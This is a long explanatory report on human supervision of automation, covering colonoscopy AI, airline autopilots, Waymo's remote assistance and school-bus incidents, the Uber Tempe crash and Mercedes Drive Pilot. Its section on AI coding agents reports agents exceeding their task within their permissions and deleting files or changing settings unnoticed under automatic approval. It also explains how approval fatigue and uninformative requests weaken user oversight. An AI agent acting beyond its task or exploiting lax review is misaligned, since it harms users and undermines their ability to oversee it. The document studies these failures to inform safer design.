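The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop.

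This still doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. Nobody randomly assigned some clinics to go without AI, so anything else that changed over those six months could have contributed. For example, the doctors' workload increased, as the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The last row is also odd, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it before it was introduced. Either their own detection had worsened by more than the AI could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

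Three months is also a short time for a specialist to forget how to recognise a polyp. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to a machine pointing polyps out. That would be closer to complacency than to skill loss, and might be quicker to reverse. The distinction would matter little to patients examined during those months, since polyps could be missed either way.

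Skill loss is plausible given the evidence, but its size is uncertain. The FAA has acted on the concern anyway. De Winter and colleagues quote its 2017 advice that airlines should "permit and encourage manual flight operations" when conditions allow, sometimes for whole flights. This is a sensible precaution, since occasional hand-flying in good weather has few downsides.

### What pilots have that drivers lack

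Airline flying shows that people and highly automated machines can share a task very safely. Pilots supervise the autopilot for most of an ordinary flight, and airliners are among the safest ways to travel. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. From 1968 to 1977, the figure was one in 350,000. Some of the improvement came from better engines, weather radar and training rather than automation.

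In the Delft debate, David Abbink argued that this works only because aviation gives pilots support that drivers don't get. Airlines select their pilots and keep testing them. The Lion Air captain had more than 6,000 flying hours and had passed a proficiency check three weeks before the crash, whereas many drivers take one test in their lives. Pilots also practise handling failures in simulators, but drivers usually experience their first silent failure in traffic.

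An airliner also has two pilots. One flies while the other monitors, reads the checklists and talks to air traffic control, and either can take over. A driver who looks down at a screen usually has nobody else assigned to watch the road.

Pilots also usually have more time than drivers. An aircraft in cruise is miles from the ground and far from other traffic, so a crew that loses its autopilot can often spend minutes working out why. Even the Nagoya crew, low on approach, had 100 seconds, while the San Antonio driver had about 12 and many drivers get less.

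None of these advantages is guaranteed to help. At Nagoya, the captain noticed almost at once that the aircraft was in the wrong mode but took nearly a minute to take the controls. On Lion Air 610, the first officer was so busy with the checklist that he did not follow what the captain was doing with the trim. Lion Air had responded to the first officer's weak results with extra briefings and practice, but the same weaknesses came back.

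If a car's automation loses track of the road, the driver can often slow down and pull over within seconds, whereas pilots have to keep the aircraft flying until they can land.

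## Machines that ask a person: robotaxis and AI agents

A robotaxi can pull over too, but it has no driver on board to decide what to do next. Its software can send a question to a person in an office, who may be on another continent. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as writing code or sorting files, may similarly ask a person for permission before acting. The person can usually do other things until a request arrives, so long hours of watching are less of a problem than for a plant operator. But the person has to answer from a few camera views or a line of text, with less context than somebody on the spot would have.

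### What happens when a robotaxi asks for help

Waymo classes its robotaxis as Level 4, so they must be able to reach a safe stop without human help. Its staff provide remote assistance, which means they give the cars information or advice. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. The replies, from the driverless-lorry company Aurora (2026) and six others including Waymo, describe roughly the same steps:

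1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request. A Waymo may do this even when it could safely carry on by itself.
2. A free agent receives the request, usually with views from the car's cameras. Motional's cars also send a proposed plan.
3. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The car's software checks the advice against its sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it.
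5. The agent moves on to a request from another car.

The software controls the steering, brakes and accelerator throughout. It also keeps working on the problem, and Waymo's letter says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Some questions are trivial, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, but others affect where the car goes. In one example from Waymo, an agent suggested a route and the software waited to take it because a cyclist was about to cross the path.

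Tesla allows an exception as a last resort, when its staff can take over a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stranded car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

The signal between a Waymo and an agent typically takes 0.15 seconds each way for agents in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those in the Philippines, where about half of them work. At 30 mph, a car travels more than 3 metres in a quarter of a second. That delay would matter a great deal to someone steering remotely, but it matters less to someone giving advice, who needs several seconds to read and answer the car's question anyway.

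For the same reason, remote assistance can't prevent most sudden collisions. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### How often they ask

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), in February the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The vehicles drove more than four million miles a week, which works out at about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty.

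These figures don't show how often the cars need help. At 30 seconds per request, agents who were always busy would answer one request for every 3 miles driven, while agents who were busy a tenth of the time would answer one for every 28 miles. All seven companies refused to disclose the rate, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called its rate a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen. The public therefore can't check Waymo's claim or compare how much help different companies' cars need.

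Motional says that about 90% of its vehicles' requests for help in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share is now about 6%. This suggests that the software has learned to handle one of the more routine problems, though it doesn't show that the total number of requests fell. The human agents are left with a stranger mix of questions, much as Bainbridge's operators were left with the tasks that designers could not automate.

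### The school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin and Atlanta. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17, according to the agency's summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to its software. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November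 5 and 17. Its account of the fault doesn't involve remote assistance.

A remote answer did play a part in a later incident, on the morning of January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

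The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The Waymo was right to stop, but it then drove past the bus because of a person's answer to its query. It might have set off anyway, as other Waymos had in the autumn. Based on the published facts, though, it would have been safer to wait than to ask.

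All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and it does for at least some kinds of advice. A car can check a suggested path with its own sensors and stay stopped if a cyclist is in the way. But when it asks for help because its own data are unclear, it has much less to check the answer against. If the lane ahead of the Waymo was empty, nothing in its path would have contradicted the agent.

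The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or was looking at outdated images. Neither seems likely to be the main cause. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence are in the Philippines. The stop arms were apparently out from before the car sent its question until it drove off, so an ordinary signal delay would have made no difference. Someone at the kerb would have had a better view, but the drivers of the other five cars were there and also passed the bus.

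Wrongly saying "No" could have led to the car hitting a child, while wrongly saying "Yes" when the signals were off would only have held up traffic for a while. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that releases a car from a stop for a school bus, though cars would then wait longer behind buses that were merely parked.

It is unclear whether remote answers contributed to other incidents. By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, some after the software update, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB later added an illegal pass from March 25 to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

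On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) says the agency will assess the update and look for the incidents' causes. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

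### How an AI agent asks

Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to fix a fault in a website. The agent reads the code and proposes a change to one file. The program running the agent pauses, displays the change and waits for a yes or no. If the programmer approves, the agent makes the change and proposes a command to test it, and the program pauses again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

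*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes other products that ask at different points. Devin, another coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan, and again when it has code changes to submit. OpenAI's Codex can work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask only when an action would reach outside it. ChatGPT Actions, which connect the chatbot to outside services, ask before each use of a tool.

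*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations in which agents need permission for actions that could do more damage. The agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They have to ask before submitting a computation or writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, partly because a change there could alter the agents' own permissions.

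### Why people stop reading

If an agent sends 300 approval requests in a session and the user spends ten seconds reading each one, the reading takes 50 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless actions. Clicking "approve" without reading is faster and almost always gives the same result, so each uneventful approval makes careful reading seem less worthwhile. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. It resembles the complacency in the flight-simulator experiment, where people missed more faults when the computer's reliability never varied.

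Claude Code's users approve 93% of its requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Users should approve most requests if an agent mostly proposes sensible actions, so this rate doesn't prove that they are careless. Nor does it show whether they read the requests they approved, or whether the 7% they refused were the harmful ones.

A history of approvals is also a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A program that offers to stop asking after 20 approvals in a row might therefore be making that offer to users who have stopped reading the requests. The study also found that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the task required. A user who checks each action separately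 may not notice, because each one can look reasonable.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. Because the study only covers reports of problems, its numbers can't show how often a careful user prevented damage.

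The 31 uninformative requests are a separate problem from fatigue. A user might see only the command "python3 setup.py", which runs a script and looks routine. The script can contain any instructions, so even a user who reads the whole request doesn't know what they are approving.

Having an agent ask for permission less often creates other problems. A user can write rules in advance, but a permission that suits one task may not suit a later one. Another program can review the agent's actions, but it can also make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated reviewers missed some actions that exceeded what deliberately ambiguous instructions had authorised.

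### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code. New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's instruction and its next stop.

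The longest turns also got longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets these changes as a gradual build-up of trust, but acknowledges that some users may simply be changing the default setting to match a preference they already had (text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

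The data could reflect better supervision. A programmer who has used the agent hundreds of times knows which tasks it handles well and which mistakes it tends to make. That programmer can follow the work as a whole and stop the agent when it goes wrong, instead of approving every small edit. An experienced driving instructor similarly comments on few of a learner's actions but uses the dual controls when needed.

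Complacency could produce the same figures. With automatic approval on, users can no longer refuse an action when the agent proposes it, so some objections that would have been refusals become interruptions. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent makes more mistakes. Interruptions would then increase even if users caught a smaller share of the mistakes.

The table gives an invented example. It assumes that users interrupt only when the agent has made a serious mistake.

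| Per 100 turns | New user | Experienced user, supervising better | Experienced user, growing complacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a serious mistake | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Share of mistakes caught | 50% | 90% | 30% |

Both experienced users interrupt at the rate Anthropic measured, but one catches three times the share of mistakes that the other does. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many mistakes the agent made, including those nobody noticed. They would also need to follow the same people over time, because people who give up on the agent after ten sessions are not counted among the experienced users.

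The Decoder read the figures more cautiously, reporting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even at an interruption rate of 9%, users let 91 of every 100 turns run.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that those who watch their AI agents and interrupt them read approval requests less closely. They may be relying on their own monitoring as the main safeguard, which works only while they are watching. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents had done. The others could review the finished code but might never discover that an agent had also changed a setting or deleted a file.

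### A stopped car and a paused program

Remote agents and programmers answer similar requests under different conditions.

| | Robotaxi | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | Seconds, often with traffic waiting | As long as the user likes |
| Undoing a wrong answer | Possible only until the car acts on it | Easy for saved files, impossible for a sent email |
| What the person can see | Camera views of the surroundings | The proposed action, and the files if the user opens them |
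| What the person knows beforehand | Usually nothing about this trip | The purpose of the task |
| Check on the answer | The car can reject advice | An approved action normally goes ahead |

The programmer seems to be under less time pressure, because a paused AI agent doesn't block traffic and the user can have lunch before answering. A car waiting in a lane may be holding up other people, and Waymo assesses its human agents on how quickly they handle requests and whether they answer correctly. Measuring speed is reasonable when a car is blocking a road, but it could encourage the agents to answer before looking properly.

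With automatic approval, the programmer loses the advantage of an agent that waits. The agent can delete a folder before the user has read the line announcing the deletion. Interrupting works for mistakes that build up over minutes, such as rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it can't prevent a harmful action that takes a fraction of a second. For those actions, the user needs to be asked first or to have a way to undo the damage.

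Programmers can often make an agent's actions reversible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints, which are saved states the user can return to, for code changes and other actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that each request show whether the action can be undone. Users could then approve edits to a backed-up file with little thought and save their attention for the few actions that can't be undone. A car can't undo passing a school bus, so its software has to resolve any doubt about the bus's signals before the car moves.

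## Three company responses: Google, Uber and Mercedes-Benz

In 2012, Google filmed its own employees as part of its self-driving car project, now Waymo, whose software could already drive on a motorway under supervision. Partly because of what it saw, Google decided to remove the driver's role altogether, and Waymo's cars have no driver. Uber paid people to sit at the wheel and watch its software. Mercedes-Benz sold a car whose driver could look away, but only on certain roads and at limited speeds.

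### Google's commuters

Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the 2012 test. Google lent its Lexus test cars to employee volunteers from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. They drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they were on camera.

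Everyone said the commute became less stressful and tiring. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. A man who loved driving his sports car had scoffed at the idea of handing over the driving, but he too enjoyed doing so on his commute.

The cameras also showed people paying less attention than they had promised. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

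Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged. But it knew of a study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control, and a car at 65 mph covers almost 500 metres in that time. It also doubted that a driver who had just looked up would understand the traffic well enough to make the right decision. It therefore chose to build cars that needed no driver, which would also help people who cannot drive. In June 2015 it introduced a prototype without pedals or a steering wheel, and Fortune (2015) reported that the company hoped to commercialise the technology by 2020.

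Google's account is weak evidence. The company didn't say how many people took part or how many of them stopped watching the road, and it published the account three years later, when it already had a driverless prototype to promote. But some of the volunteers relaxed within weeks, even though they had more reason to pay attention than most car owners do, since they had signed a promise and their employer was filming them.

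Without a driver, the software had to handle everything a driver would have caught, and developing it took years. Waymo now runs thousands of robotaxis with no driver on board, but remote staff still respond to their requests for guidance, and the software can still make serious mistakes, as the school-bus incidents show.

Even a company that plans to sell driverless cars has to test unfinished software on public roads. Someone usually has to watch the software during those tests, so the company faces the same problem with its own staff.

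### Tempe, March 2018

Uber tested its self-driving software in modified Volvo XC90s with an employee at the wheel. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

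The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was doing about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Uber's fleet had covered the same route about 50,000 times. Herzberg was walking across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from 350 feet away, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
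|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along that lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
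| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It then predicted the object's path from assumptions about its type, such as that a vehicle follows its lane and an unknown object stays where it is. None of these assumptions allowed for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a path only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

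At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised an emergency and then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the car would brake firmly only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

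Removing the one-second delay alone might not have saved the pedestrian. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit. The recorded speeds suggest that the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even if it had started braking at once. The 4.4 seconds the system took to recognise the danger after detecting her mattered more. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

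### The brakes Uber switched off

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Meyer (2019) repeats federal investigators' early explanation that this was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report explains that both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and that the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

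The second reason is the problem of deciding which of two machines should have control. Uber avoided it by turning one of them off, which left the operator as the only backup.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path and speed. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In most cases it didn't need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests car safety, recreated the crash on a track with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

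Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed road tests with Volvo's braking switched on. It had changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system should have priority. The technical conflict was therefore real, but the companies could solve it.

### The operator and her employer

Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. Their three weeks of training included a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in Tempe, had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

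A cabin camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the road where the crash later happened. Just before the crash, she looked down for about 5 seconds. She looked up 1 second before impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Her personal phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that it had distracted her. Her lawyers disputed this, according to Newsday (2023), saying that phone was playing the programme on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging app on another phone. She had first told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity. In all three accounts, she was not watching the road.

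The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The street lighting was good enough for that, although video from the car's camera makes the road look much darker.

Uber had made this inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then had the driver do the recording as well so it could run more cars, reasoning that a new tablet had made the task simpler. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and might have discouraged the driver from using a phone.

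Google had changed its plans because of what its cabin cameras recorded, but Uber's managers rarely looked at their recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rules. They fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

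When the tests resumed, Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph. These measures address the problem more directly than telling operators to concentrate.

### Who answered for the crash

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Local prosecutors had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so they passed the criminal case to another Arizona county. In March 2019 that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

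Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that such a crash was bound to happen once Uber had removed the second employee.

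The safety investigators blamed more parties than the courts did. They found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. They listed several contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Arizona's lax supervision of testing; and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

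A civil jury can divide fault by percentages, as the Key Largo jury did between McGee and Tesla. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a crime, and poor management may not be one. The outcome in Tempe therefore doesn't mean that Uber's decisions were harmless, but the only person convicted was the safety driver, who had the least say over the car's design.

### Blame for the nearest person

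In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, who studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage, argues that the person operating an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, this protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. It can happen without anybody intending it.

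Her idea only partly fits the Tempe crash. Vasquez would probably have prevented it if she had done her job, so it was reasonable to blame her. But it would be a mistake to blame only her, because replacing her with another lone operator would have left the same weaknesses in place.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including David Abbink from the Delft debate, tested whether the public blames drivers less when those drivers are less able to prevent a crash. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a story. In every version, a car drove itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it couldn't handle and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to take over, and the car crashed.

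The driver's behaviour beforehand varied:

- The driver was watching the road.
- The driver spent a few seconds looking for a podcast.
- The driver's mind wandered briefly to dinner.
- The driver read news articles for a few minutes.
- The driver was absorbed in a daydream about holiday plans.

Participants rated how aware the driver was and how able they were to take control, then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were. All scales ran from 0 to 100.

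Participants rated distracted drivers about 46 points less aware than attentive ones, and they rated drivers they considered less aware as less able to take control. Yet they blamed distracted drivers about 15 points more than attentive ones, although the margin of error ran from almost 0 to about 32. They gave the manufacturer about 56 points less responsibility than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. They didn't shift blame to either when the driver was distracted.

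They also blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to read or look for a podcast. Beckers and colleagues find this unreasonable, because long periods of supervision make people's minds wander. They argue that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the outcome.

That principle is convincing for the daydreamer and for the driver who was watching the road but had no time to act. It is less convincing for the driver reading the news. A person who can't respond because of something they chose to do is usually still responsible, as a drunk driver is. Many participants reasoned this way, pointing out that the driver had agreed to supervise the car.

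The study has other limits. Most participants had never or rarely driven a partly automated car, and their median age was 25. Nobody told them what research has found about supervising automation, so the results don't show what an informed jury would decide. The holiday daydream was meant to represent a long distraction, but in the published description it lasts only "a few seconds", which weakens the finding that a longer distraction made no clear difference to blame.

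Manufacturers have less reason to change a design that makes drivers inattentive if they expect the public to blame the driver. Accepting responsibility gives them a stronger reason to make the car safe without constant supervision.

### Mercedes-Benz and Level 3

Mercedes-Benz accepted that responsibility with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. While it was on, the driver could watch a film, according to Carscoops, but could still be at fault for ignoring a takeover request.

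To make this possible, Mercedes restricted where the system worked. In the United States, Drive Pilot arrived in late 2023 on two expensive models. It worked only in California and Nevada, at up to about 60 km/h, which in practice limited it to motorway traffic jams. In Germany, the speed limit for the system later rose to 95 km/h. A notice to dealers from Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) describes an update that made the system available in more situations, including some roadworks.

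UN Regulation No. 157 sets the rules for such systems in Germany and many other countries. It first allowed them at speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to respond. After requesting a takeover, it must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before beginning to stop by itself. It can act sooner if a collision is imminent or it has a serious fault.

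Ten seconds is much more notice than the Xiaomi driver had, but the car has to drive safely until the driver responds, which becomes harder as speed increases. The last column assumes hard braking on a dry road and no reaction time.

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 17 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 44 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 82 m |

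In a traffic jam, the car can stop within a few car lengths, and the vehicles behind are also moving slowly. At 130 km/h, it has to identify a stationary vehicle from more than 80 metres away, the kind of task BlueCruise failed at in San Antonio. The speed limit therefore restricted the software to conditions it could handle without supervision.

It also made the product less useful. In January 2026, Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported that Mercedes had withdrawn Drive Pilot for the time being. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* explains that too few customers wanted a system that had so many restrictions and could require them to take over driving within seconds. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites rising costs and changes among suppliers. In the United States, Mercedes also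 faced different rules in each state.

None of these reasons is a safety failure. But Drive Pilot worked in so few places that it provides only weak evidence of how well drivers take over when a Level 3 car prompts them to.

The company has replaced it with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that can follow a whole navigation route through a city. Mercedes describes it as "Level 2++", but SAE International has no such level, and the driver has to supervise throughout. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) reports that a related system for hands-free motorway driving will arrive in Germany at the end of 2026 and work at up to 130 km/h. Selected owners in California will get early access to both systems in December, and the rest of the US will follow in spring 2027, according to *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me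 Everywhere* (Bierenkoven).

Mercedes still intends to return to Level 3. The company is developing a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi, according to WardsAuto. Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that Ford and General Motors both plan to launch systems in 2028 that let drivers take their eyes off the road. A usable Level 3 system would have to cover more roads and higher speeds than Drive Pilot did, so these companies will have to solve the problem that Mercedes avoided by limiting Drive Pilot to low speeds.

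### Easy to sell, harder to make safe

Most new passenger cars in China and millions of Teslas now have Level 2 systems, which seems to contradict the idea that partly reliable automation is hard to deploy.

Level 2 systems are easier to sell partly because the driver makes up for what the software can't do. A Level 3 car needs backup steering, brakes and power so that it can keep control after a fault until somebody takes over. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes would have to add these to its new system to reach Level 3. The manufacturer of a Level 2 system can leave them out and expect the driver to step in. It can also offer the system on more roads and leave most of the legal responsibility with the driver.

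Buyers have good reasons to want these systems too. Google's volunteers had a less tiring commute every day, while a serious failure might never happen to them. If it does, it may hurt someone else, like the driver of the stopped Honda in San Antonio. The price of the car doesn't include that risk to other people, so strong sales are poor evidence that the risk is small.

*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found that in reported crashes from 2015 to 2025, distraction made up 28.7% of the contributing factors for partly automated cars, compared with 9.8% for other vehicles. This is consistent with drivers paying less attention when the car helps, but journalists may also be more likely to mention distraction when a car was partly driving itself. The percentages also don't show which cars crash more often per kilometre.

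Commercial failure is equally poor evidence that a system is dangerous. Drive Pilot sold badly because its restrictions meant it did too little for its price, but those restrictions also made it easier to keep safe. In Germany, Mercedes's new Level 2 system will drive 35 km/h faster than its Level 3 system did. It can do so because the driver is again responsible for noticing its mistakes, and the higher speed leaves the driver less time to react.

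## Whether partial automation is worse than manual or full automation

When Mercedes-Benz replaced its Level 3 system with a Level 2 one, it gave drivers back the job of catching the software's mistakes. How dangerous that is depends on how often the software makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver fails to correct it. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* multiplies these two rates when it adds up the failures of a supervised test car. With a term for crashes that come from sharing control, the sum is:

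crashes per million km = f × m + n

- f is the number of dangerous machine failures per million km, meaning those that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in.
- m is the share of those failures that the person misses or handles too late.
- n is the number of crashes per million km that the interaction itself causes, such as mode errors.

The San Antonio crash belongs under f × m, because neither the car nor its driver reacted to the Honda. The crashes in which Tesla drivers accidentally switched off the automatic steering belong under n.

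### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose manual driving leads to 1 crash per million km, n is 0, and each driver covers 15,000 km a year.

| System | f | How often a driver meets a failure | m | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 1,000 | 15 times a year | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| Better | 20 | Once in about 3 years | 10% | 2 |
| Driverless | 0.1 | Once in about 670 years | 100% | 0.1 |

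The crude system fails so often that its driver stays alert and misses only one failure in 2,000. The better system fails a fiftieth as often, but its driver no longer expects failures and misses one in ten. The better system therefore has four times as many crashes as the crude one and twice as many as manual driving. The driverless car has nobody to catch its failures, but it fails very rarely.

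To match manual driving, the driver of the better system could miss at most 5% of its failures, since 20 × 5% = 1. In general, the break-even value of m is (1 − n) ÷ f. If mode errors and similar mistakes added 0.2 crashes per million km, the driver could miss at most 4%.

The driver is still useful in this example, because without one the better system would crash 20 times per million km. A driverless car can therefore be safer than a supervised one only if its software is much better. Taking the driver out of an existing Level 2 car would make it far more dangerous.

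### When better software makes things worse

Improving the software increases crashes only if m grows by a larger factor than f shrinks. From the crude system to the better one, f falls by a factor of 50 and m rises by a factor of 200. If m had risen by a factor of less than 50, to below 2.5%, the better system would have been safer.

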